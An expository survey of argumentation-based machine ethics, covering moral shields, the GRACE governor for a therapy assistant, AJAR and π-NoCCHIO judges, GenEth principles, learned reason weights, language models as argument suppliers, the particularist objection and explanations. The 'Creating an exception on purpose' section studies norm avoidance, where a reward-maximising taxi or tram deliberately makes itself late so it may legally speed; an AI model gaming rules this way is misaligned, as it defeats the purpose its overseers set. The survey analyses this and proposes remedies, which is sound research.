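In the initial tests, the agent learned its rules from the judge's feedback and followed the duties it inferred. The experiments included worlds with random events, altered versions of a familiar world, and a larger map. Dargasz also compared the agent with a popular alternative from multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which an agent receives separate moral and instrumental rewards. The designers combine these rewards so that the policy with the highest combined reward is also ethical. Dargasz regards the comparison as further evidence of the design's potential, but also reports limitations of the architecture and shortcomings of the implementation.

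These results show that the feedback rule can work in practice, though under favourable conditions. The automated judge gives a reason for every objection and never contradicts itself, whereas hospital staff would not reliably do either. Dargasz also discusses the criticism that the reasoning neglects consequences and their probabilities. This matters even on the bridge, where the agent has the same duty to attempt a rescue whether it is nearly certain to succeed or nearly certain to arrive too late.

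### A governor for a therapy assistant

Jahn and colleagues took the moral shield of the bridge world as the starting point for their architecture, GRACE (Governor for Reason-Aligned ContainmEnt). They want it to contain agents of almost any design, including language models. A language model agent produces text and calls other programs, so nobody can list all its possible actions as one can on a grid.

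GRACE divides each decision among three modules:

1. The *moral module* extracts the morally relevant facts from what the agent observes and applies default rules to them. Its output is a set of permissible types of behaviour, such as "protect this information".
2. The *decision-making module* contains the original agent. It looks for the action that serves the task best within the permitted types.
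3. The *guard* checks the proposed action before the agent carries it out. It can block the action, ask for another or suggest one.

The rules have variables, so one rule covers many cases. Under one rule, if X is private information, the assistant should protect X. Under another, if the patient expresses a wish X, the assistant should follow X, and this rule ranks above the privacy rule. A third rule, added after the objection about the patient who announced that he was going to the park to hurt himself, requires the assistant to report a foreseeable risk of harm. It also ranks above the privacy rule.

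Jahn and colleagues continue the example with a patient who writes the same message but adds a request not to intervene. All three rules now apply. The duty to report defeats the duty to protect his location, but it also conflicts with his wish, and neither of those two has priority over the other. The moral module therefore passes both "report the risk" and "follow the wish" to the decision-making module as permissible. The decision-making module may then estimate how serious the danger is and whether an intervention would succeed. If it decides to report and proposes to call a number, the guard checks whether the number belongs to an emergency service.

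The patient has turned the assistant's duty to report into an option by adding one sentence. The decision to call for help now falls to a component designed to succeed as a therapist, which may have learned that patients return more often when it does what they ask. The moral advisor could object again and settle the priority, but only after the assistant had failed someone. Designers who use GRACE should probably look for unranked conflicts before deployment and present each one to the advisor as a hypothetical case.

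The guard's test also needs a clearer definition. It accepts an action that satisfies *some* permissible type of behaviour, which is right when the types are alternatives, as in the example. But suppose a patient mentions his address and asks the assistant not to talk about his family. The assistant can respect both, yet an answer that protected the address but discussed his brother would satisfy one of the two types and pass a literal reading of the test. The bridge shield avoids this because it requires an action to comply with every duty in the chosen scenario.

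GRACE makes it easier to find out what went wrong. When the advisor objects to an action, the moral module checks whether its output had permitted that action. If so, it revises its rules. If not, the decision-making module violated the limits and the guard failed to stop it, so the moral module sends the objection to both of them.

Jahn and colleagues worked through the therapy cases by hand. They cite two proof-of-concept programs that Dargasz released in January 2026, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, and are developing a complete open-source version. They still planned to measure how much the moral guidance reduces performance and increases computing time, and to test how reliably the agent keeps to its norms in unfamiliar situations. They also planned studies with human overseers to find out whether GRACE can incorporate their advice and how good its justifications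 are. Without those studies, nobody knows whether a clinician would give the kind of feedback the design needs.

### Judges who set the reward

AJAR ("A Judging Agents-based RL-framework") is an earlier framework that uses arguments to calculate a reward. Benoît Alcaraz developed it with colleagues and describes it in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*. It assigns each moral value a separate judge, a small program with a graph of arguments. Some arguments count for the agent's last action, some count against it, and some only attack other arguments.

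After each action, the judge selects the arguments that apply in the new state and computes the grounded extension. In one version, its score is the share of accepted arguments in the action's favour:

score = pros / (pros + cons)

If a judge accepts no arguments for or against what the system did, the score is ½. For example, a judge might evaluate a heating system for environmental sustainability. "High gas emissions" counts against what the system did, and if the judge accepts only this argument, the score is 0. If "the system is rarely on" also applies, it defeats the emissions argument, and the score rises to ½. A function chosen by the designers then combines the judges' scores with the ordinary reward for the task.

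The arguments show why a judge gave a low score, but combining the scores raises the same problem of scale as Baum and colleagues' weighted sum. The judges also never debate, so an argument about health cannot defeat one about sustainability. Alcaraz concedes that the choice of how to combine the scores is largely arbitrary. He considers such trade-offs acceptable for moral values but not for norms, because an agent should not be free to break a norm whenever the reward is high enough.

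### A taxi that counts its violations

His later design, π-NoCCHIO, addresses both problems. It borrows the idea of stored representatives from the Jiminy advisor. Each party has an "avatar", a set of that party's arguments about when a norm applies. The avatars judge the result after the agent acts, and only during training, whereas in Jiminy they advise the agent before it acts.

The judge examines each norm separately. The norm is an argument in a graph, and the avatars' exceptions attack it. If the norm is in the grounded extension and the agent has not complied with it, the agent receives a violation signal of −1. Otherwise it receives 0.

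Suppose an autonomous taxi stops on a city street next to an almost empty car park. A norm forbids stopping on the road. The taxi company's avatar argues that taxis are an exception, and the law enforcement avatar argues that the exception does not hold when there is parking nearby. The law enforcement avatar's argument defeats the exception, so the norm stands and the taxi has committed a violation.

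If the dispute about an exception ends in a tie, the judge applies an order of priority among the parties. If that does not break the tie, the judge disregards the norm and records no violation. This gives the agent the benefit of the doubt, which seems wrong for norms that protect people from serious harm.

The agent learns two sets of Q values, one for the expected reward and one for the expected number of violations. It first keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations, and then chooses the one with the highest expected reward. In an example from the thesis, the taxi is approaching a customer in a zone with a limit of 50 km/h and a car park nearby:

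| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 100 | 1 |
| Drive on at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive on at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive on at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi continues at 50 km/h, and would do so however much the company paid for punctuality. The separate count therefore works like the lexical ordering that can replace a deontic filter, except that it also includes future violations. For tasks that end after a limited time, Alcaraz also recommends a discount factor of 1 for violations, so that a distant but inevitable violation counts in full. With a factor of 0.99, a violation sixty steps away would count as only 0.55 of a violation.

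He tested the design on a ten-by-ten grid, where a taxi has to collect a passenger and deliver them to a building without driving on the pavement, speeding or stopping illegally. Two avatars, representing the taxi company and law enforcement, argue about the exceptions. The agent trained for two million steps, which took about ten minutes on a laptop.

| Version of the test | Result |
|---|---|
| Basic version | reward of 77, where the best possible without violations is 79 |
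| No time penalty before the pickup, and a bonus for it | the best possible reward, 140.5, without violations |
| An operator's command enforces the speed limit at random, whatever the exceptions | the agent adapts and obeys the limit |
| A shortcut across one square of pavement | the strict agent avoids it, and a tolerant variant takes it |

Only a taxi on duty may stop for a passenger. In the basic version, the taxi lost two points because its information about the time was too coarse for it to foresee when its shift began. The tolerant variant accepts any action whose expected violations exceed the minimum by no more than a fixed margin. Because the margin applies to each decision separately, an agent with a margin of 0.3 could accept an average of three avoidable violations over ten decisions.

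The experiments show that an agent can learn norms with disputed exceptions. But Alcaraz tested only three norms on a small grid, which is little evidence of how an agent would perform in a city, and he compared two variants of his own design only with each other.

The avatars are not needed after training, so the company can remove them from the vehicle and keep its arguments confidential. Alcaraz suggests reconnecting them after an accident to work out which norms applied. Investigators would learn how the judge would have evaluated the taxi's conduct, but the taxi acted on its Q values, which may have been wrong.

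### Creating an exception on purpose

The taxi got its perfect score in the second test by waiting until evening to pick up its passenger and then driving fast. This violated no rules, because a taxi that has a passenger in the evening counts as late, and a late taxi may speed. The taxi also had no reason to avoid waiting, since there was no penalty for delay before the pickup.

Alcaraz calls this *norm avoidance*, in which the agent follows the letter of a norm but exploits its exceptions to defeat its purpose. In his example, a tram may exceed the speed limit only if it is behind schedule. If it is rewarded for carrying more passengers, it will wait at a stop until it is late, and then speed. A shield would not prevent this either, since the policy behind it still optimizes for reward within the rules.

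His remedy is to have the agent track its own responsibility for exceptions. It counts as responsible for an exception if it chose an action that made the exception more likely than some alternative would have. The simplest version ranks three aims: avoiding violations, then avoiding the use of exceptions for which the agent is responsible, then maximising the reward. More elaborate versions also make the agent prefer a fully compliant route to the goal if one exists, and let it use an exception that arose while it was pursuing another legitimate goal. For example, a household's energy system that used less power to share some with its neighbours could then use a rule that lets low consumers buy extra.

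Alcaraz constructed six small environments to represent the possible cases. An agent that only maximised reward behaved correctly in one of them. The simplest remedy worked in four, a version that also looks for compliant routes worked in five, and the most elaborate version worked in all six. He chose the cases to fit his own definition of norm avoidance, so the perfect result mainly confirms that the method implements the definition. The more elaborate versions also require someone to specify which states count as goals.

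### What a proof can establish

The kind of guarantee that Baum and colleagues wanted requires formal verification, which checks every possibility in a model of the system. A perfect score on six cases does not provide it, and neither do two million training steps. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues showed that they could verify that an agent selecting among plans according to a given ethical policy chooses the most ethical plan available, given its beliefs.

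A shield is well suited to such a check because the proof doesn't have to cover the neural network behind it. If the rules mention twenty yes-or-no facts, there are about a million combinations, and a computer can go through them all. For each one, it can check that the shield leaves the agent at least one action, or that the shield forbids standing idle if somebody is drowning and no other duty applies. The check would also have exposed the gap in the lifeguard example, where nothing protects the person on the bridge.

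These proofs concern what the agent may do next. Proving what will happen, such as that the cart never enters a corridor it cannot leave, also requires a model of the environment. Makarova and Abbas, whose method Alcaraz describes, let the agent learn the probability of each transition between states. They then unfold the possible futures into a tree, mark the states that break a norm, and compute a policy that completes the mission while avoiding those states. The guarantees are strong, but they exclude transitions with a probability below a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 1 per cent, the proof leaves out an accident that has a probability of 0.5 per cent at each step, although it will probably happen at least once in 200 steps. The method also requires enough memory for the whole model, and it does not cover situations in which every path breaks some norm.

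π-NoCCHIO learns without a model of the environment, which lets it cope with larger worlds but leaves nothing comparable to verify. Alcaraz lists formal guarantees as future work.

All such proofs depend on the agent recognising the morally relevant facts, just as the robot that must not enter an occupied lift depends on its camera. *Acting for the Right Reasons* assumes that the labels are given, along with the list of first steps for each type of action.

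False alarms matter as well as missed detections, because the shield forces the agent to act on them. Suppose somebody is in the water during one step in 1,000, and the agent's camera detects 95 per cent of these cases but raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of the other steps. Fewer than one alarm in eleven would then be real. If rescue has priority over waiting, the agent might push somebody off the bridge while responding to a false alarm.

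The therapy assistant has a harder task because patients do not always say that they will hurt themselves. One might write that he will not need next week's appointment. If the moral module does not recognise this as a sign of danger, the rule about reporting harm is never triggered. The assistant then cancels the appointment, and the guard correctly confirms that this breaks no rule.

*Acting for the Right Reasons* distinguishes internal from external justification, which is useful in such a case. An action is internally justified if the reasons the agent has support it, and externally justified if the reasons that actually exist support it. Formal verification can establish internal justification. For external justification, somebody also has to measure how often the system overlooks or misreads the facts, using patients like those it will serve.

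## Where the principles, priorities and arguments come from

Whether an action is externally justified also depends on whether the agent has the right rules. A proof can show that a shield always puts rescue before waiting, but somebody has to supply that priority first. Designers can write rules and priorities by hand, induce them from cases that experts have judged, estimate numerical weights from data, or ask a language model for arguments.

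| Source | What goes in | What comes out | How an error would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | the designers' knowledge of the setting | readable rules and priorities | readers can spot a bad rule, but a missing exception appears only when a case needs it |
| Induction from verdicts | pairs of actions, their scores on several duties, and experts' preferences | a principle made up of numerical conditions | a new verdict contradicts the principle, but a wrong score can go unnoticed |
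| Estimated weights | judged cases and a list of the relevant reasons | a number for each reason | the weights fail to reproduce known verdicts, but wrong weights may also fit |
| Language models | a question or a text | arguments in plain language, often with scores | readers can dispute an argument, but may not notice that one is missing |

### Rules written by hand

Rules are easy to read, but a complete set is hard to write. Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit (2024), in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, point out that designers who encode moral knowledge by hand have to foresee every way context could matter. In their example, a woman has promised her mother to eat a piece of cake, but her niece is hungry, and both the woman and the niece would enjoy it. The niece stole a toy earlier that day, which counts against giving her the cake, but she regrets it, and the mother releases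 the woman from her promise. Each of these seven facts may or may not hold. Even after impossible combinations, such as regret without a theft, are excluded, rules for this one decision have to give the right answer in 72 situations.

Laws take less work to encode because legislators have written them as rules. Programmers turned the British Nationality Act into a logic program as early as 1986. Tools can also reduce the clerical work. Chaput, who helped develop AJAR, wrote a web application for drawing argument graphs, but its users still have to think of the arguments.

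A reader can often find a bad rule just by reading it, like the one that sends the hospital robot to a reanimation it lacks the energy to perform. Interactions between rules are harder to find, because a set of 300 rules contains 44,850 pairs that might conflict.

### Principles induced from ethicists' verdicts

Experts may find it easier to judge particular cases than to state general rules. GenEth, a program by the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, searches for a principle that fits such judgments. It uses inductive logic programming, a technique for learning logical rules from examples. The Andersons used GenEth to develop a "value-driven agent", a robot that assists an elderly person. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) formalised this agent and turned its comparisons into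 arguments.

Each training case compares two actions. The ethicists score how far each action satisfies or violates each relevant duty, from 2 to −2, and say which action is preferable. GenEth subtracts one action's scores from the other's and looks for minimum differences that the preferred actions meet and the rejected ones do not.

Suppose only harm and autonomy matter, and the ethicists prefer an action that is 2 points better at preventing harm and 1 point worse at respecting autonomy. Relative to the preferred action, the rejected one scores −2 on harm and +1 on autonomy. GenEth starts with minimums so low that every action meets them, and raises them until the rejected action fails. Raising the minimum for harm to −1 is enough here. The resulting principle would accept any action that is at most 1 point worse at preventing harm, whatever its effect on autonomy. This goes far beyond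 what the ethicists said, so further cases have to correct it.

The finished principle for the eldercare robot has ten clauses, each with a minimum for every one of seven duties. An action is preferable to another if it meets all the minimums in at least one clause. The robot chooses among six actions as follows:

1. It reduces its sensor data to ten yes-or-no facts, such as "the patient has refused her medication".
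2. A decision tree, which the Andersons derived from an ethicist's examples, uses these facts to score each action on each duty.
3. The principle compares the actions in pairs and sorts them, and the robot performs the first one.

Suppose the robot has a full battery and has reminded the patient to take her medication, but she has refused. It can warn her that it will notify an overseer, or it can go to its charger. The table compares the two.

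| Duty | Warn | Charge | Difference | Minimum in clause 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honour commitments | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Stay ready for work | 0 | 1 | −1 | −4 |
| Prevent harm to the patient | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Do good to the patient | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Avoid a lack of interaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Respect autonomy | −1 | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| Prevent persistent immobility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Warning meets every minimum in clause 7, and charging meets no clause when the comparison is reversed, so warning is preferable. The clause's minimum for autonomy is −4, which excludes nothing because two scores can't differ by more than 4. If the other minimums hold, the clause therefore allows any loss of autonomy to prevent one point of harm. Someone who finds this too paternalistic can object to the clause, although few nurses would notice the problem in a row of seven numbers.

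Liao and colleagues generate arguments from the scores and the principle while the robot is running. They use assumption-based argumentation, a form of structured argumentation in which every attack targets an assumption. The argument for charging rests on the assumption that the effects of charging are acceptable. A second argument, based on the effects of warning and clause 7, attacks this assumption. In this situation there are ten arguments, four for actions and six against the effects of actions. Nothing attacks the argument for warning, so it belongs to the grounded extension, which is also the only preferred extension.

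Any mistake in the scores carries over into the arguments. If the decision tree gave warning a 0 instead of a 1 for preventing harm, warning would satisfy no duty and the robot would construct no argument for it. The robot would then notify the overseer without first warning the patient, even though every remaining argument would still follow correctly from the scores.

The principle can also fail to determine which of two actions is preferable. When the battery is low, charging gets a 2 for readiness. Under clause 9, charging is then preferable to returning to the place where the robot waits for tasks, but under clause 4, returning is preferable to charging. Liao and colleagues say that the rules for constructing arguments stay the same, but their own definitions add a rule representing the preference under clause 9. The omission makes no difference in their example because warning still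 defeats both charging and returning.

A more serious problem is that the preferences can be circular. Suppose the robot has only three options, with the scores below. Each option also scores 1 for readiness and 0 on the remaining duties.

| Option | Prevent harm | Prevent immobility | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| B | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Under clause 1, A is preferable to B because it does 2 points better at preventing immobility. Under clause 10, B is preferable to C and C to A, because in each case the preferable option prevents more harm and does only 1 point worse on immobility. No clause supports the reverse of any of these preferences, so they form a circle. The option that a sorting program put first would depend on the order in which it compared them. The arguments would attack one another in a ring of three, so no non-empty set would be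 admissible and the robot would have nothing to act on. Liao and colleagues' proof that the sorted list and the arguments always agree assumes that the first action in the list is preferable to all the others. The decision tree may never produce these scores, but GenEth does not rule them out, because it checks the principle only against the training cases. Designers could check for circles by going through all 1,024 combinations of the ten facts.

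Liao and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not record which cases produced which clause. A reviewer can trace the warning to clause 7, but not to the verdicts behind that clause or the people who gave them. The training cases are also ones on which ethicists agreed, so applying the principle to cases on which they would disagree requires extrapolation.

Donaldson and his co-authors warn designers against deriving an "ought" from an "is", which philosophers call the naturalistic fallacy. Learning from ethicists' verdicts is less open to this charge than learning from what people do, because a verdict is already a judgment about what ought to happen. But agreement among several ethicists does not make them right, and induction adds no support to their verdicts.

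### Estimating the weights of reasons

Some researchers learn the relative importance of reasons from data. An early example is *ORLA* (Otero Moreira, Craandijk and Bex, 2023), in which an agent starts with expert-written arguments and uses reinforcement learning to rank them by how much they improve its performance score. Such a ranking shows how useful each argument is for a task, which may differ from its moral importance.

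Alcaraz and colleagues instead estimate weights from moral verdicts. They represent a case as a graph in which each reason counts for or against an option and has a default weight. An undercutter cancels a reason, an attenuator reduces its weight, and an amplifier increases it. For each option, the program adds up the final weights of the reasons for it and subtracts those of the reasons against it. It then permits the option with the highest total.

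In the cake example, the promise and the woman's own pleasure each have a weight of 2 in favour of eating the cake. The niece's hunger (3) and pleasure (2) count in favour of giving it to her, and the theft (3) counts against. Eating the cake totals 4 and giving it away totals 2. But once the niece's regret reduces the weight of the theft to 1 and the mother's release cancels the promise, eating totals 2 and giving totals 4, so the woman ought to give the cake away.

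Alcaraz and colleagues chose these weights themselves. To estimate weights automatically, they use a genetic algorithm. It starts with ten candidate lists of weights between 0 and 5 and counts how many training verdicts each list reproduces. It is more likely to keep lists with higher counts. The algorithm combines parts of some lists, changes a few weights at random, and repeats the process for 100 generations.

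All the cases in the experiments were artificial. The program generated a large random graph with known weights and derived 500 cases from it. It then hid the weights, trained on 200 cases and predicted the permissible options in the other 300. The table gives ranges because Alcaraz and colleagues tried four formulas for how attenuators and amplifiers change a weight. "Considerations" include reasons, undercutters, attenuators and amplifiers.

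| Test | Accuracy on new cases |
|---|---|
| 50 considerations | 90.3 to 94.7 per cent |
| 100 considerations, one formula | above 80 per cent |
| 50 considerations, with a 40 per cent chance of replacing each training verdict by a random one | 90.6 to 94.7 per cent |
| No learning, every weight set to 2.5 | 62.0 to 72.6 per cent |

The last row matters most for judging the method. The program is given in advance which facts are reasons, which option each one supports, and what cancels what. With this structure alone, it gets roughly two thirds of the cases right, and the learned weights add between 22 and 28 percentage points. On a hospital ward, somebody would have to supply the structure, which is much of the work that learning was supposed to save. Alcaraz and colleagues suggest using domain experts and say the framework is not ready for real applications.

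Real verdicts could also be harder to fit than artificial ones, which come from weighing exactly the reasons given to the program. If nurses' verdicts partly depended on an unlisted reason, such as a patient's fear of machines, the algorithm would adjust the other weights to compensate. It would also learn little about rare emergencies. If only one of the 200 training cases involved a cardiac arrest, a badly wrong weight for that reason would lower a list's score by a single point.

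The experts must resolve contradictory verdicts before GenEth can learn from them. The genetic algorithm can learn from contradictory verdicts, which makes it more practical, but it may hide a serious moral disagreement by treating the minority's verdicts as noise.

Streit (2024), in *From Metaethics to Machine Decisions*, develops the weighing model further and bases an artificial agent on it. The agent learns normative information, and he tests it for accuracy and robustness. Pireaud and co-authors (2026) instead predict whether a participant in a debate will change their mind. They learn the weights in the formula that computes each argument's strength. These weights reflect what persuades people, so a designer who used them for moral decisions would commit the fallacy that Donaldson and his co-authors describe.

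### Language models as suppliers of arguments

A language model can produce arguments about a new situation even if nobody has written rules for it. Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026), in *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, consider this a way to avoid relying on hand-built knowledge bases, which have limited formal argumentation for decades. A model can extract arguments and attacks from a text or generate new ones. Older programs needed training for each of these tasks, whereas current models often need only a few examples in the prompt.

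Research that Vasileiou and colleagues survey suggests that errors accumulate from step to step. In one test, models prepared an argumentative essay from start to finish. They did well on the individual steps but worse when each step depended on the results of the last. The steps in building an argument graph depend on each other in a similar way. If a model identified the arguments, then the attacks, then the scores, and got each step right 90 per cent of the time, only about 73 per cent of its graphs would be free of errors.

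Whether the graph controls the answer depends on the design. If a model writes down some arguments and then answers the question itself, its answer may not depend on them. Freedman and colleagues (2025) avoid this in a claim-checking system where the language model constructs the graph and assigns the scores, but a fixed algorithm computes the answer. Anyone who changes an argument can then see how the answer changes. The model still has a great deal of influence because it determines which arguments are included and their initial strengths.

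*OMOUAI* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy discussion tool with the same division of labour. A user debates a proposal with simulated stakeholders, experts and devil's advocates, and the designers give each of these personas three to five value commitments. A language model writes the personas' arguments and scores each one between 0 and 1. When the user adds an argument, the model suggests what that argument supports or attacks, and the user confirms or corrects the suggestion. A fixed formula then calculates the proposal's strength, which starts at a neutral 0.5.

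The result of DF-QuAD, one of the available formulas, depends heavily on which arguments the model supplies. Suppose the proposal is that robots should check on patients at night, with one supporting argument of strength 0.8 and one objection of strength 0.6. The difference is 0.2, so the formula moves the proposal's score 20% of the way from a neutral 0.5 to 1, which gives 0.6. If the model then repeats the objection in different words, the two objections have a combined strength of 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84, and the score falls to 0.48, slightly below neutral. The formula is transparent, but a user has to notice that the two objections are the same. Vasileiou and colleagues warn that the arguments reflect the biases of the underlying models and ask domain experts to evaluate them. They report no trial with users.

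In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) tested whether nine models could defend their moral arguments about 200 dilemmas without an obvious answer. For each response, a judge model identified the type of argument and prompted the tested model with the critical questions that argumentation theory associates with that type. For an argument from consequences, one question could be how likely the consequences are. Two judge models then assessed whether the claims in the tested model's answers were acceptable, relevant and sufficient to support the conclusion. Where possible, the researchers tested both the reasoning before the verdict and the justification after it.

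About 18 per cent of the 6,778 assessments found a failure on at least one criterion. The rates varied widely:

| Model | Assessments with a failure |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (justifications only) | 1.0 per cent |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 3.3 per cent |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.3 per cent |
| GLM 5.1 | 7.5 per cent |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 per cent |
| Kimi K2.6 | 11.3 per cent |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 12.8 per cent |
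| Llama 3.3 | 50.6 per cent |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.8 per cent |

The models almost never gave irrelevant answers. Most failures occurred because the models qualified their claims until the claims gave the conclusion too little support. Only 2.1 per cent of the assessments found that a model had contradicted or abandoned its original argument. Some of the hedging may have been honest, since a good objection should sometimes make a person less certain. The ranking also warrants caution because the two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were among the nine models. The judges agreed in 89.6 per cent of cases on whether a defence had failed, and people reviewed the rest.

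Henselmans and colleagues deliberately did not assess whether the verdicts were right, so a utilitarian and a deontological defence could both get full marks. A model that can defend either side is useful for finding arguments that designers have overlooked. Its skill is not evidence of which argument should prevail, however, so the priorities have to come from another source.

It also matters which text the designers use. For each model, the justification used a different type of argument from the reasoning in at least a fifth of the dilemmas. Arguments from consequences made up about 8 per cent of the reasoning and 16 per cent of the justifications. A graph built from the models' public answers would thus contain about twice as many of them as one built from the reasoning. (Neither text necessarily reports what produced the verdict.)

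### The particularist objection

Rules, induced principles and default weights depend on some moral knowledge carrying over from one case to the next. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy, in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), denies that morality depends on general principles. His argument starts from holism about reasons, the view that a fact that favours an action in one case may be irrelevant in another, or even count against it. A patient's request for privacy is normally a reason for the robot to stay outside. But if she has harmed herself before and suddenly asks to be left alone, the same request may be a reason to go in. Dancy holds that a good judge needs sensitivity to the particular case, which no list of principles can replace.

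The value-driven agent is especially open to this objection. Because its clauses contain only minimums, a higher score on a duty can never make an action less preferable. Context can affect the decision only through the scores, for example when a low battery raises the value of charging. No clause could represent a situation in which respecting a patient's wish was the wrong thing to care about.

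The usual reply is that reasons can be general and still have exceptions. Alcaraz and colleagues take a moderate view, on which every reason has a default weight and undercutters, attenuators or amplifiers explain any departure from it. In their graphs, these modifiers can reduce a reason's weight to zero but cannot turn a reason against an action into a reason for it. For the patient who has harmed herself, designers would cancel the ordinary privacy reason and add a new reason to enter when a patient at risk asks to be left alone. Horty's default rules can handle the case in a similar way, and a judge's objection can supply the new rule. Holism alone therefore does not show that a machine cannot use rules, since rules with exceptions can produce the same verdicts.

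The weight of a reason can even depend on the other options. *Balancing for Agent Decision Making through Argumentation* (Yu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) formalises an example by the philosopher Chris Tucker. A child is trapped in a burning building, and a passer-by can save the child and suffer severe burns, stand and watch, or keep a promise to meet a friend at a café. In this theory, a reason's justifying weight helps to make an option permissible, while its requiring weight helps to make the alternatives impermissible. Going to the café has a justifying weight of 25 when the alternative is watching, but 525 when the alternative is the rescue, because it then also avoids the burns. Standing and watching is impermissible, but going to the café is permissible because 525 exceeds the rescue's requiring weight of 100.

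Many people would reject this verdict, and could do so by disputing the numbers. But the example also shows that context-dependence would give a learning program more weights to estimate. With five options, a reason for one of them could have four different weights, one for each alternative. Yu and colleagues take the weights as given and define an independence assumption under which a reason keeps the same weight in every comparison. That assumption would make weights much easier to estimate, but particularists dispute that kind of generality.

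The reply to Dancy requires accepting that designers can never know their list of exceptions is complete, so any guarantee covers only the considerations that somebody has already listed. A nurse who reads "a request for privacy is a reason to stay outside" cannot predict what the robot will do unless she also knows what cancels the rule. The reply also gives judgments about cases a kind of priority over rules, because designers add a new exception only when somebody sees that the existing rules give the wrong answer. The machine depends on people to notice these errors because it cannot do so itself.

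A designer convinced by Dancy could do without principles and train a neural network directly on cases that people have judged. The developers of Delphi did this in 2021, and Alcaraz and colleagues credit it with an impressive ability to generalise to new situations. But it is unclear what such a network has learned, so a reviewer would have no rule to inspect or correct. Defeasible rules seem the better choice for a hospital, as long as nobody treats them as complete. The robot could still leave a patient alone because nobody had thought of a case like hers. To reduce this risk, designers could make it call staff whenever a situation differs too much from the judged cases. They would then need a general rule about which differences matter, and a particularist would expect that rule to have exceptions too.

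## Turning the arguments into an explanation

If the hospital robot leaves a patient alone because nobody foresaw a case like hers, it should at least be able to give its reasons, so that people can find the missing exception. Baum and colleagues expect this ability to be a by-product of deciding by argument. The robot's explanations would be what the philosopher Donald Davidson called rationalisations, which explain an action by giving the agent's reasons for it.

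This claim treats a record, a justification and an explanation as the same thing. The stored graph is a record of everything that went into the decision. A justification is the part of the graph that supports the chosen option. An explanation is what a particular person needs to hear to understand the choice. Only the record is a by-product of the decision, and Baum and colleagues leave open how to get from it to the other two.

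In the final version of the Jiminy advisor, Liao and colleagues draw on Tim Miller's survey of how people explain things to one another. People usually ask why one thing happened instead of another. They expect to hear one or two causes, not all of them, and a good answer takes account of what they already know. A graph with thousands of arguments does none of this, so turning it into an explanation still takes a lot of work.

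### Why the smart home called the police

In 2019, Liao and colleagues wrote out an explanation for the smart home that detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's room and calls the police. It has three parts:

- *Derivation.* The home observed a child smoking marijuana. One norm counts this as illegal behaviour, and another requires a call to the police about illegal behaviour.
- *Choice of extension.* The home selected the extension with this argument because it does best on the ranking of values under the democratic rule.
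- *Defence.* The home accepts the argument because it rejects every argument that attacks it.

One can present the defence as a dialogue, in which somebody raises each objection and the home replies with an argument it accepts.

| Objection to calling the police | Reply |
|---|---|
| The parents know, so the home should leave the police out (A) | The smoking is illegal, so the police should hear about it (B) |
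| The company should not report its customers (C) | The smoking is illegal, so the police should hear about it (B) |
| The smoking may be medical, so one cannot infer that it is illegal (D) | The home observed that it is recreational (E) |

The reply to the medical objection gives the parents something they can check, but the replies to A and C only repeat the argument under attack. The home accepts B because it rejects A, and it rejects A because it accepts B. Dung's definitions allow an argument to defend itself in this way, but such a defence explains very little. If the home had not called the police, the same method would have produced an equally good defence of that decision, with A and B swapped.

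A stricter kind of dialogue, which corresponds to the grounded extension, does not let the defender use an argument twice. Under this rule, nobody could defend either decision about the police, which seems to represent the dispute more fairly.

The comparison of values settled the matter. Liao and colleagues mention it only by naming the democratic rule, which would mean nothing to most parents, and they give no reason for the ranking or for that rule. A more honest explanation would be that the home could have defended either decision, and that it called the police because somebody had ranked legality above parental responsibility and set the home to compare only the highest value on each side.

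A chain of defence works much better as an explanation when it ends in an argument that nothing attacks. Liao and colleagues give an example with the Andersons' eldercare robot, whose sensor data indicate both that its battery is low and that it is fully charged. Suppose a technician asks why the robot treats the battery as low. The objection is that a fully charged battery cannot be low if it is working normally. The reply is that this battery is not working normally, and the robot has no argument that attacks this reply.

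In the final version of Jiminy, a chain can also end in a rule that ranks the parties. For example, the smart speaker obeys the law instead of protecting its user's privacy because a rule ranks the law above the user when there is a serious danger. The user can dispute the rule or deny that there was a danger. In the 2019 version, the parents could only dispute a general ranking of values.

### How short a justification can be

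A sound chain of defence may be too long for a nurse who has only ten seconds to read it. In 2015, Fan and Toni observed that Dung's rules identify good sets of arguments without showing why a particular argument is good. They defined explanations that contain only the arguments needed to defend the one in question, as Liao and colleagues report.

In the smart home, the smallest set that defends the call to the police is {B, E}, because B alone does not counter the medical objection. The decision not to call the police needs only A, because A attacks its only attacker, B. This second justification therefore omits the manufacturer's argument and the observation about recreational use. Its length reflects only the number of attacks on A, although a parent might think the shorter justification is the stronger one.

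In *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022) extract short reasons from the logical formula that defines a principle. Their example is a plan with one good action and two bad ones, such as a care robot's plan to fetch a patient some water, read her diary and lie to her nurse. If the robot's principle rejects any plan that contains an inherently bad action, reading the diary and lying are each a sufficient reason to reject this one, so the system could give either.

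But a user who heard only about the diary might remove that step and find the plan still impermissible. Krarup and colleagues therefore also compute "necessary reasons", the smallest set that includes something from every sufficient reason. Here it contains both bad actions, so the user learns that both must be removed. This seems the better default for anyone who wants to correct the plan. A single sufficient reason is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the rejection was right.

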